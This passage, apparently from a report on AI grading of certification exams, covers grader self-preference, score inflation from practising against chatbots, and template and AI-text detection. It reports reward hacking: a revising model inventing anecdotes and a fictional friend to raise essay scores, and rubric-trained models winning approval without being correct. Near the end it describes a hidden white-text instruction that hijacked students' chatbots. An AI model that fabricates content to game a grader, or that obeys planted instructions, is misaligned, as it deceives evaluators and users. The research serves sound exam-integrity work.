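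Several models then rewrite each letter with instructions to keep the decision and every reason as they are. Someone has to check that they did, since models tend to fix mistakes without being asked. It is worth adding a version by a professional human editor to show whether the grader rewards good editing in general or machine prose in particular. Each grader under consideration scores every version separately, several times, with the real exam's prompt and claim file and no hint of who wrote it. The graders should include some of the models that did the rewriting. Trained people score the versions too, but they should not see two versions of a letter close together, or they will recognize it.

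The table shows invented average content marks for one set of letters.

| Version of the letter | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's own words | 60 | 64 | 56 | 60 |
| Rewritten by model A | 70 | 71 | 63 | 62 |
| Rewritten by model B | 66 | 73 | 62 | 61 |
| Rewritten by model C | 65 | 69 | 64 | 60 |

Grader B is generous and grader C is harsh, but that affects every row. The content is identical in all four rows, so content marks should hardly change. Human graders raised theirs by one point on average for the rewritten letters, perhaps because a clearer letter is easier to follow. The AI graders gave an average of 60 to letters in the candidates' own words and 66 to letters that a different model had rewritten. The AI models' shared preference for machine-written prose therefore adds about five points beyond the human graders' one-point increase.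 When the grader's own model had rewritten the letter, the average was 69, another three points higher. A letter that would get 62 in the candidate's own words would get about 68 if a different model rewrote it and 71, a pass, if the grader's own model did.

Style marks need to be interpreted differently, because a rewritten letter may deserve a higher mark. For these, we count as bias only the part of the AI grader's increase that exceeds the human graders' increase.

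Żatuchin's calculations can help in choosing the size of such an audit. With five models and 200 choices in each cell, a study would detect an own-model premium of five percentage points about 66% of the time. Using 3,000 choices per cell raises this to 85%, and using eight models with 200 choices per cell raises it to 86%. Adding models helps because each pairing of writer and grader has its own quirks, which more texts from the same pairing can't average away. His figures are for choices between two texts, not for marks, but the same reasoning probably applies to marks.

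The audit also needs to match the real exam. In the hiring audit, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased evaluator when it saw only the letters and the most neutral when it also saw the CVs. An issuer that tested it on letters without the claim file could reject the most neutral grader. Pagan and colleagues expect their ranking to change as companies update the models, so the audit needs repeating when the grader changes or candidates move to a new chatbot.

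If the lift turns out to be large, the easiest thing to try is telling the grader not to consider whether a person or an AI wrote the text. When Xu and colleagues did this with résumés, self-preference fell from 79% to 30% for one model but only from 72% to 60% for another. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote seemed to work better, cutting GPT-4o's figure from 82% to 30%. But two extra judges choosing at random would have halved it to 41%, so much of the improvement may come from noise diluting the preference. An exam that adopted this fix could have a grader that is less biased but also worse at telling good letters from bad ones.

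The issuer can also have a model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before scoring its content. Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. But the model could improve a weak letter or drop a sentence that earned marks. The issuer can check for both problems by rewriting the audit letters the same way and comparing the content marks human graders give them before and after.

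## Measuring how far practice against a grader inflates the score

The crossed audit compares finished letters, but a candidate can also revise a letter draft by draft to suit a grader. For the complaints exam, she writes a letter about a practice claim, gives it to a chatbot with the published rubric, and asks for a mark and advice, using the chatbot as a stand-in for the official grader. She then revises the letter and asks for a new mark, keeping each change that raises it, until the mark stops rising.

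Suppose her mark climbs from 58 to 74. She may have learned to check the policy's exclusions before deciding a claim, which will help her at work. She may also have learned that this chatbot gives higher marks to letters with headings. And because she kept whichever draft scored highest, some of the rise is luck. If she can submit the practised letter from home, all of these gains count towards the official mark. In a supervised exam on a new claim, she keeps any habits she learned, including using headings, but not the gain from luck.

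Candidates may be more likely to seek help when software judges their work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), participants assigned to an AI assessor used outside help twice as often as those assigned to a human, as measured by whether they pasted in text.

### The luck in picking the best draft

Suppose a candidate writes ten equally good drafts and the stand-in grader scores them on a six-point scale. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest of the ten will be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which makes it about 0.77 points too high.

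The official score benefits only as far as the two graders make the same errors. If both graders' errors have standard deviation s and correlate at r, and m is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws, then:

luck in the stand-in's score = m × s

luck in the official score = r × m × s

| Drafts scored | m | Luck in the stand-in's score (s = 0.5) | Luck in the official score (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
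| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.56 |

In the complaints exam, a spread of five marks would give the best of ten drafts 7.7 extra marks from the chatbot and 3.8 from the official grader. Those 3.8 marks would lift a letter worth 67 over the pass mark of 70, but they assume a correlation of 0.5. The errors of the nine models in Kohli's study correlated at 0.39 on a different task, and using that figure would reduce the gain from the official grader to 3.0 marks.

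Real drafts depart from this calculation because successive revisions share most of their text. The stand-in's errors on them are therefore similar, so picking the highest-scoring draft gains less from luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied the same loop without a person, in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite that scores better on a set of test questions. About half of the variance in measurement error was common to all the rewrites in a round. If that held for a candidate's drafts, the spread of errors between drafts would fall from 0.5 to 0.35, and the best of ten would gain 0.54 points instead of 0.77.

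Drafts also differ in real quality, so the best-scoring one tends to be better than average. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the grader's error has one of 0.5. The combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.5²), or 0.58, and the best of ten drafts scores about 0.90 above the average. Only 0.09 ÷ 0.34 of that gain, about 0.24 points, reflects higher quality.

A grader's overall agreement with people is a poor guide to how well it picks among answers to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from some prompts getting better answers than others. Picking the highest-scoring answer achieved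 21% of the improvement that perfect picking would have.

In Hu and Tang's loops, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction was often a real improvement, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were, depending on the setting. When the model reused the same 16 test questions, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on questions it had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A candidate who polishes her answers to three practice claims is much closer to the 16-question case.

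### Retakes

Each retake gives a candidate another chance at a lucky error from the official grader, and that error counts in full toward the score. If the pass mark is 70 and the error has a standard deviation of five marks, a candidate whose true level is 65 has a 16% chance of passing on one attempt. If she learns nothing between attempts and the errors are independent, her chance of passing at least once is 40% in three attempts and 58% in five.

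Exams that draw on a question bank have the same problem. Someone who can answer 30 of the 50 questions behind an OpenAI Academy badge would reach the 80% pass mark on a ten-question assessment about 14% of the time. Over five attempts, they would have about a 53% chance of passing at least once.

Issuers usually worry more about candidates seeing the same questions again. *Repeat Testing Effects on Credentialing Exams* found that failed candidates who got the identical exam again gained no more than those who got a new one. That is reassuring for an exam with many separate questions, but it probably does not carry over to the complaints exam, where a candidate has only two claims to remember and can ask a chatbot for a model letter about each before retaking it.

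Health Education England, in advice on doctors' exams, suggested at most four resits, then at least a year of targeted training, then no more than two further attempts. It reasoned that a better score after further training is evidence of better skill. It added that false passes among these late attempts are probably few compared with those at the first sitting.

### Experiments on revising against a model's score

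In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model scored an essay from 1 to 10 and gave advice, another copy revised it, and the pair did this five times. Three hired readers scored each version using the same rubric, and no reader saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

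With GPT-3.5, the model's scores climbed and then levelled off, while the readers' scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the model's scores were still too high, but the readers' scores were also rising by the end.

In one of the published GPT-4 sequences, an essay's score rose as the revising copy added invented details. The essay was about happiness, and the scoring copy's feedback was that it needed personal examples. The revising copy added a made-up anecdote about the writer's "college years", although the essay was for a college application, and the mark for depth went from 7 to 9. The next draft added an invented friend called Lisa, a lawyer, and got 10 on every criterion.

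The inflation depended on which drafts the scoring copy was given. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that was given one draft at a time produced scores close to the readers'. The gap between the model's scores and the readers' was large when the scorer and the reviser were given the same earlier drafts, and statistically insignificant when one was given more than the other. An official grader is given only the final letter, so it resembles the fresh copy. If a candidate keeps asking for marks in one long conversation, those marks are likely to be more inflated than her official score.

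Those models are now several generations old. More recent experiments use AI reviewers of research papers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a single automated rewrite raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points across 60 papers and 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, though one of the four prompts told the rewriting model to attack the reviewer.

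In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran 984 papers through ten rounds of review and revision, using Qwen3.6-35B for both, and also rescored the unedited papers.

| What happened to the paper | Score fell | Score stayed the same | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only rescoring | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Ten rounds of cosmetic edits | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Ten rounds with fabricated evidence allowed | 28% | 36% | 36% |

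After cosmetic edits, 36% of papers scored higher, but 27% scored higher without any edits. The edits therefore had a small effect, though it was larger for papers that the conference had rejected, of which 42% scored higher and 19% scored lower. A prompt closely modelled on the one in the earlier study had no significant effect. Hatzel and colleagues compared the first score with the last, so an author who kept the best of ten versions would have gained more by chance. Nobody asked human reviewers to read the edited papers, so it is unclear whether some had become clearer and deserved their higher scores.

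Researchers who train language models on rubric scores run a far more intensive version of the loop, with thousands of attempts optimized only for the score. Their results show where scores and quality diverge, but they don't predict what a candidate will achieve in an evening of practice.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated grader errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a model on medical questions, with an LLM grader ticking off the rubric's criteria, and had three stronger models check the ticks. With a weak grader, the share of newly awarded ticks that were wrong rose from 39% early in training to 65% later. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The usual mistakes were accepting part of a requirement, crediting what the answer only implied, and crediting an answer that matched a criterion's topic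 but not its claim.

The strong grader did not make up for what the rubric left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while the same judges without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

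The complaints rubric has the same slant if all its criteria are like "names the clause" and "gives the reason", because a candidate who practises against it learns to add things. The issuer can include criteria that deduct marks for a false statement about the policy or a reason that doesn't apply, and can have human graders mark a sample of letters as a whole, without the checklist. For model training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring against a random part of the rubric each time, so that no fixed formula works. An exam would have to use the same selection for every candidate at a sitting, and using fewer criteria would make scores less reliable.

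As another defence, the complaints grader could decide the claim from the file before it reads the letter. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), models trained against a judge of school mathematics answers often learned to win approval without getting more answers right. A small judge accepted more than 60% of the models' wrong answers when it started from the given answer, and 1% or less when it had to commit to its own solution first. If the complaints grader misreads the policy, though, it will mark down candidates who read it correctly, so a person should check its decision for each claim file before the exam.

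### What learners keep when the chatbot is gone

The argument that practice teaches skill rests on trials in which people practised with AI and then worked without it. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 adults five rules for professional writing. Some then practised on a badly written cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote text according to those rules, some practised alone, and some did not practise. Everyone then improved a new letter unaided. The AI group did 0.38 standard deviations better than those who practised alone, and 0.41 better a day later, despite typing about a quarter as much in practice.

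GPT-4o scored those letters on the five rules the tool was designed to apply. The difference was smaller when independent readers picked which of two applicants they would rather interview. They chose letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from the solo group 50%. In a second trial, GPT-4o's scores put practice with AI 0.20 standard deviations ahead of feedback from professional editors, while the readers saw no difference. So the learning looks real, but the AI grader's scores probably overstate its value to an employer.

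Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 supervised undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Graders rated the essays of students who could use ChatGPT 0.34 standard deviations higher than those of students who could not. A week later, without aids, the same students' new essays on the topic still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher. The students who had used ChatGPT mainly to write for them, about 9% of users, no longer had an advantage. That comparison is only suggestive, because the group was small and students chose how to use ChatGPT.

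In a large field trial, Ferman, Lima and Riva (2020, *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*) gave Brazilian schools software that scored practice essays for the ENEM exam, with or without extra feedback from human graders. Both versions raised students' scores on the real exam essay, and the human feedback did not raise them further. This is the closest match to a candidate practising against a stand-in for the real grader, because people mark the real ENEM essay.

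Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites studies from several fields in which people who practised with unrestricted AI help did worse on a later unaided test than those who had practised without it. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, and that their scores with AI overstated their later unaided performance. People who struggle may also ask for more help, which would explain part of the difference. Still, those who did more of the reasoning themselves gained more skill.

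Who does the thinking seems to matter most, but it doesn't explain everything. In another of Lira and colleagues' experiments, people who only looked at a letter rewritten by AI learned as much as those who used the tool. Readers can pick up the rules of good style from a good letter. Lira and colleagues doubt that this extends to mathematics or programming, where a finished answer often doesn't show how someone reached it. Deciding an insurance claim is more like mathematics in this respect. Practice with a chatbot will therefore probably teach the complaints candidates more about style than about policies, and a candidate who pastes in its decisions may learn nothing about policies.

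### How an issuer can check

An issuer can measure the inflation with a small trial of 200 learners. A random half get the rubric and a chatbot to practise against, while the rest spend the same time on the same materials without a chatbot. Everyone then writes two supervised letters about unseen claims, one of the kind practised (storm damage, say) and one of a kind that nobody practised. The official grader scores both letters, and so do trained people who don't know which group each learner was in. People are better second graders than another model, which may well share the official grader's errors.

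The numbers below are invented. Each one is the average lead of the chatbot group over the other group, in marks.

| Letter | Official grader | Human graders |
|---|---|---|
| New claim, practised kind | 8 | 5 |
| New claim, unpractised kind | 5 | 4 |

The official exam would show a gain of 8 marks. Of these, 3 come from a better fit to the AI grader, because human graders don't award them. Another 1 comes from skill that works only on storm claims, which matters if the certificate covers every kind of claim. The remaining 4 are the improvement the certificate is supposed to reflect. If the exam also lets candidates submit practised letters from home, the issuer should score those too, since their marks also reflect the luck of the best draft and whatever the chatbot wrote.

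With 100 learners in each group and a standard deviation of 12 marks in their scores, the lead in any one cell is uncertain by about 3 marks either way. The gap between the two graders can be estimated more precisely because both score the same letters. If their disagreement on individual letters has a standard deviation of 7 marks, the gap is uncertain by about 2 marks either way. A trial of this size could therefore detect a fit of 3 marks but could not distinguish 4 marks of skill from 5.

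Recruits in a trial may try less hard than real candidates, or practise for a shorter time. Koretz and Béguin (2010), writing about school tests, proposed building the check into the live exam instead. Some questions follow the familiar pattern, others test the same skill in a form that coaching has not targeted, and a growing gap between scores on the two suggests inflation. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports three pilot studies of this method. The complaints exam could ask for one letter in the usual form and replace the other with a note to a colleague who has decided a claim wrongly. The two tasks may differ in difficulty for honest candidates, so the issuer needs a baseline from people who have not practised. It also has to change the unfamiliar task regularly so that candidates can't prepare for it.

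These checks work for groups. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 percentage points. An exam with two letters gives far less information about one person. An issuer that finds 3 marks of inflation should therefore change the grader, the rubric or the tasks rather than subtract 3 marks from a candidate it suspects of practising.

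## Catching templates and memorized answers as candidates change tactics

Unlike practice with a chatbot, memorizing a text can leave evidence in a finished letter. Candidates who learned the text from the same website hand in the same words, and software can search for the repetition. Test makers have run such searches for more than a decade, and candidates have responded by changing what they memorize.

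### Nonsense essays and stock phrases

Les Perelman, a writing researcher formerly at MIT, used to fool essay-scoring programs with essays he wrote himself. Defenders of the programs said that an expert writer could do this but a student couldn't. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman describes how he and three colleagues tested that claim with a computer program, which is less intelligent than any student. The program, BABEL, takes a few keywords and produces grammatical but meaningless sentences full of long, rare words, such as "The reply to this query is that knowledge is vehemently and boisterously contemporary."

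He submitted BABEL essays to ScoreItNow!, the ETS practice service, where e-rater scored 38 of them. None got less than 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Length seems to have helped, since the 16 top-scoring essays all had at least 896 words and the four that got a 4 were the shortest.

ETS researchers responded with a detector for BABEL's nonsense essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions and found that e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. E-rater's formula adds up feature values without checking whether real candidates ever produce such values. BABEL's words were so rare that its vocabulary values did not overlap with those of real essays. A second program, trained on the same features, separated 21,851 new BABEL essays from 19,409 real ones without a mistake. It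 flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from live exams, and human graders had already given all but one of those a 1 or declared them unscorable. In a high-stakes exam, flagged essays go to a person.

In his 2020 reply, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman argued that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because no candidate can run BABEL in an exam room. He said the real problem is that test-preparation companies know e-rater's weaknesses and coach candidates to exploit them.

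ETS's own evidence suggests that coached phrases alone have little effect on scores. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) studied "shell" language, the stock wording that can frame an argument on any topic. They ran a shell detector on more than 200,000 GRE essays, checked it against the judgement of two scoring experts, and then had a selection of essays rescored. They found no evidence that shell had affected the official scores. Human graders contributed to those scores, though, so shell may still affect a score from software alone. Cahill and colleagues describe a closer test of software scoring, in which other researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the e-rater scores did not change.

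Neither study covers a candidate who memorizes most of an essay.

### How Pearson measures overlap with a template

Candidates for the Pearson Test of English can memorize one template and fill in its gaps to suit the question, instead of learning a separate essay for every question in a large pool. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) reprint one such template, which they found through a web search, in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*. It begins with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a gap. The template has only four gaps and supplies well over 200 words, enough on its own to reach Pearson's minimum length for full marks on form.

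Pearson's software has given zero to off-topic essays since the test began in 2009. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) explains that this rule stopped working well against templates because a good template, read by itself, looks relevant to almost any question. Human graders have the same difficulty. They tend to give a template the benefit of the doubt at first, and recognize it only after reading nearly the same words several times.

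Samant and colleagues' detector compares each essay with a list of known templates. It first cuts the templates into shorter pieces to also catch candidates who combine parts of several. Then it slides a window of a few words along the essay and compares the contents with similar windows from the template pieces and the exam question. The detector uses the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another, so changing a few words does not hide a long copied passage.

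Suppose an essay has 250 words, of which 150 match a template and another 30 come from the question. The detector then records that:

- 100 words (40%) match no template
- 220 words (88%) do not come from the question
- 70 words (28%) match neither, and so count as the candidate's own

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, turns these six numbers into a score from 0 to 1. The detector flags an essay when the score passes a threshold, which was 0.8 in the published test. Samant and colleagues could have trained a language model on labelled essays instead, but it would have tended to learn the particular templates in its training data. Because the detector uses a list of templates, Pearson can add a new one without retraining anything.

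### Why human labels disagree

Pearson needed people to label essays before it could train the detector, and people often disagree about what counts as a template. In one exercise, 4,000 essays were each read twice. Both readers found templating in 2,392 essays and neither did in 698, so they agreed 77% of the time. But about 71% of the essays were labelled as templated in each set of readings, and two readers guessing at that rate would agree 59% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.446.

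The difficult cases are the 910 essays on which the readers disagreed. Some candidates start from a memorized opening and then write a good deal themselves. Stock phrases are also part of ordinary essay writing, and Hughes and Clesham point out that an essay without any, not even "in conclusion", would be less well organized. Before treating an essay as gamed, Pearson's graders therefore check whether memorized text makes up a significant part of it and whether the rest fails to address the question adequately.

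Experts labelled a separate set of 319 essays as having little or no templating, some, or a significant amount. Samant and colleagues trained the detector on 213 of these essays to find only the last group, then tested it on the other 106. It flagged 32 of the 55 heavily templated test essays (58% recall) and none of the other 51 (100% precision). Some of the essays it missed used templates that were not on its list, and in others the experts had been stricter than the software. It also wrongly flagged four training essays, all of which contained some templated language.

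### What 51 essays without a false alarm can prove

A test on 51 essays says little about rare errors. If the detector wrongly flags a share p of such essays, the chance that it flags none of the 51 is (1 − p)⁵¹. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/51) ≈ 0.057

Pearson's result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to about 5.7%. Suppose 10,000 candidates take the test and 1,000 of them use templates. At 58.2% recall, the detector catches 582 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, it also flags 513 of the 9,000 honest candidates, so nearly half of the flagged candidates are honest. The detector had perfect precision in Pearson's test, but more than half of the essays in that sample were heavily templated, and a larger share of its flags are wrong when templates are rarer.

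| False-alarm rate | Honest candidates flagged if 1,000 in 10,000 use templates | Share of flags that are wrong | Honest candidates flagged if 100 in 10,000 use templates | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 2% | 10 | 15% |
| 1% | 90 | 13% | 99 | 63% |
| 5.7% | 513 | 47% | 564 | 91% |

The true rate is probably well below 5.7%, since some of the 51 essays included a little templating, which ought to make them harder to clear than fully honest ones. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an issuer would need about 3,000 honest essays with no false alarms. Before a release, Pearson runs the detector on recent live essays and has people check a sample of the flagged ones. This takes less work and directly measures how many flags are wrong, although the checkers are the same kind of readers who agreed only 77% of the time.

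### Why detection falls after each release

After Pearson released its first model, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues doubted that candidates had given up templates. They read recent essays and watched social media, where influencers were saying that the "algorithm had changed", and concluded that candidates had moved to new templates.

Pearson then added templates from the web to its list and began to look for others automatically. Hughes and Clesham describe how software compares large numbers of essays with one another and extracts recurring passages, and researchers then remove ordinary linking phrases. Detections jumped with each new release, then fell again as coaches changed their advice. Pearson removed the dates and percentages from its published graph, so outsiders can't tell how quickly a release loses its effect.

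Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) explain in *Hitting a Moving Target* why the contest between detectors and the people trying to evade them persists. Each release of a detector fixes what it will flag until the next one, so people can adjust to it in the meantime, and they can adjust again after each update. The issuer also rarely learns which unflagged texts it should have caught, so it has few correct labels to retrain on.

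They suggest running the detector after a batch of texts has arrived, so that it can look for similarities among them. People who use the same tool tend to produce similar text, and this shows up in a large batch even when no single text looks suspicious. The method suits templates well, because one that a coach sells to thousands of candidates is easy to find. It doesn't work on a fresh essay that a tutor writes for one client, because there is nothing to match it against. The first buyers of a new template will still get through, but an issuer can rerun each updated detector on older essays to see how many earlier versions missed.

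Template detection has had one good effect. Samant and colleagues report that online videos now tell candidates that a template alone won't earn a high score, and that they need to address the question, fill the gaps with more than single words and avoid errors in what they add. In the terms of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the detector has reduced the benefit of memorizing enough to make some real writing worth the effort. However, this is Pearson's impression of the videos, and the paper gives no data on whether candidates followed the advice.

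### Detectors of AI-written text

A list of templates is little help against chatbots because they can write a new essay every time. The most common alternative, according to Hao's *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), is a classifier trained on human and machine essays, often with perplexity as one of its signals. For exams with a small, fixed set of questions, Hao also describes generating perhaps 200 machine essays per question in advance and searching candidates' answers for overlap. This can reveal a memorized machine-written paragraph in an otherwise human essay, a mix that most classifiers handle badly.

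The best detectors are now very accurate on text written entirely by a model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models on more than 36,000 documents. Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini one. Hao's chapter, published earlier that year, says that asking a chatbot who wrote an essay is highly unreliable, but this is out of date for the newest models. One of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram. The documents averaged 751 words, about three times the length of a PTE essay, and Hao warns that accuracy drops sharply on short answers.

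Detectors' accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on a company's older models and set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. The detectors caught more than 85% of the rewrites from 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, but only 27% from GPT-5 and 3.8% from Meta's Muse-Glimmer. They had caught more than 99% from Meta's previous model.

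Retraining on every version helped less than one might expect. The table compares three ways of screening the same kind of text, with Muse-Glimmer as the newest model.

| Screening method | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, one per version, where any one can raise a flag | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One detector trained on all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
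| Pangram 3.3.2, a commercial detector | 0.02% | 79.8% |

An issuer that runs every available detector to avoid missing something also adds up their false alarms, and together the detectors flagged about one human writer in eight. Pangram almost never flagged a human writer, but it missed four in five Muse-Glimmer rewrites. It missed only 6.5% of GPT-5's, so a newer model isn't always harder to catch. Ren and colleagues saw a similar drop in detection with GPT-5.4, when the same version of Pangram labelled 66% of the model's abstracts as fully human.

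These results are compatible with the 97%. Both experiments on abstracts used an older version of Pangram, and a rewrite is harder to recognize than text a model wrote from scratch because it keeps the human author's ideas. Detection also depends on subject matter. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) found that Pangram 4 caught only 32% of mathematical proofs by leading models when it worked from text extracted from a PDF.

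Hao's own experiment is the closest to an exam. He had seven OpenAI models write 400 essays each on two public GRE questions and trained a separate detector for each model. Detectors for five of the models, from GPT-4 to o3-mini, also worked well on one another's essays. They did poorly on essays from GPT-5 and o4-mini, and the detectors for those two did poorly on essays from the other five. A detector trained on essays from all seven worked well on each. But the test used only 100 human essays, so by the same arithmetic as in the Pearson example, even a result with no false alarms would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

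For the complaints exam, suppose again that 1,000 of 10,000 candidates hand in machine-written letters. A detector that works as well as Pangram 4.1 did in Desai's test catches about 970 and accuses hardly any honest candidates. If a new chatbot appears and the miss rate rises to 80%, the detector catches 200. The missed letters give honest candidates nothing to complain about, so the issuer may not notice the change. It can check by having each major new model answer some retired exam questions and counting how many of the answers the detector catches. Nakajima and Mizuno also suggest an early warning that takes little work: comparing word frequencies in the new model's text with those in older models' text. The more the frequencies differed, the less well detection carried over, with a rank correlation of −0.85.

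### The risk to people writing in a second language

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that several public detectors wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often than native ones. Hao considers that study small. He cites later work, to which he contributed, that used a large dataset and found no such bias in carefully built detectors. Both findings can be true because detectors vary widely.

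Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, taken from an editing company's files. Among manuscripts written before ChatGPT, the share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. After a native speaker had corrected the English, one detector's false-alarm rate fell from 17% to 8%, while another's rose from 25% to 32%. A candidate who pays a human editor could therefore become more or less likely to be flagged, depending on which detector the issuer uses. Binoculars had the lowest false-alarm rate, but in Nakajima and Mizuno's test it missed more than two thirds of each model's rewrites.

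The leading commercial detectors look much safer. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested two of them on applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of those who applied before ChatGPT, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. They found no sign of a higher rate for international applicants or for those who had submitted English test scores. Each applicant wrote about five essays of 250 to 500 words, so the rate per essay was lower. These figures count only essays labelled AI-written (with high confidence, for GPTZero). Including "mixed" labels raised the false alarms considerably, so an issuer should not treat such a label as evidence against anyone.

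Short answers remain a concern. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the detection company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. A PTE essay has 200 to 300 words, and a complaint letter may be shorter. The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors and people mistake some autistic writers' style for AI, but no large study has measured this. An issuer can reduce these risks by testing its detector on supervised answers from each large group of candidates, at the length its exam requires.

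### What a flag can justify

As with planted instructions, a flag can justify a closer look at an answer, but not a fail. Pearson has moved in this direction. In 2022 its software began giving zero to any answer whose gaming score exceeded a threshold, and in 2024 Pearson announced that human experts would review such decisions.

A template flag comes with the matching passage, so the reviewer can compare the essay with the template, see what the candidate added and ask whether the addition answers the question. The candidate can see the same evidence and dispute it. Dedicated detectors of AI-written text usually give only a label and a probability, with no source to compare. Desai's general-purpose models do give reasons and quotations, but a person could have written a quoted phrase even if its style resembles a chatbot's.

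Rereading a flagged answer won't settle the matter either. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge whether 100 essays were human or AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have rated the AI one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and one of the five gave nearly every essay the same rating. The issuer's reviewers therefore need evidence from outside the text. Hao recommends keystroke logs or video of the writing session, and comparing the suspect answer with one the candidate wrote under supervision.

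## Choosing exam conditions that make skill hard to fake

An issuer can prevent much of the doubt about who wrote an answer by choosing where candidates write, which devices they have and whether anyone questions them about their answers. Two American university courses in 2026 show what can happen when students take an exam unsupervised.

### Two midterms without supervision

Jason Gibson, who teaches history at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, posted a midterm question about the Industrial Revolution online and hid an instruction in white text telling students' chatbots to add some nonsense about Madagascar. According to TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026), 32 of the 35 students in two classes handed in answers that followed the instruction. One essay contained the line "Madagascar floats sideways through the afternoon."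 All 32 failed that part of the exam.

The trap catches only students who paste in the question and hand in the output unread. The other three may have worked alone, or they may have used a chatbot and deleted the odd sentence. The trap can also catch the wrong person. The Daily Wire reports that two students contested their grades and one succeeded. She said that dark mode had made the text visible on her screen and that she had taken it for part of the question. Screen-reading software for blind candidates would probably read such text aloud too. Oswalt and Williams report that Gibson does not intend to use the method again, and a credential issuer shouldn't adopt it, especially now that candidates have heard of it.

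In March 2026, the economist Roberto Serrano gave 86 students at Brown University a take-home, closed-book midterm, his first in 34 years there, because some students were too traumatized by a fatal shooting on campus to sit in a classroom. Gioino (2026) reports in *Humanity has chosen to become idiots* that 40 students scored 100 and the class average was 96, compared with 65 to 80 in earlier years, although Serrano had made the exam harder than usual. When the graders gave ChatGPT the questions, it produced a convoluted argument for a problem that has a simple proof, and the same argument appeared in dozens of students' answers.

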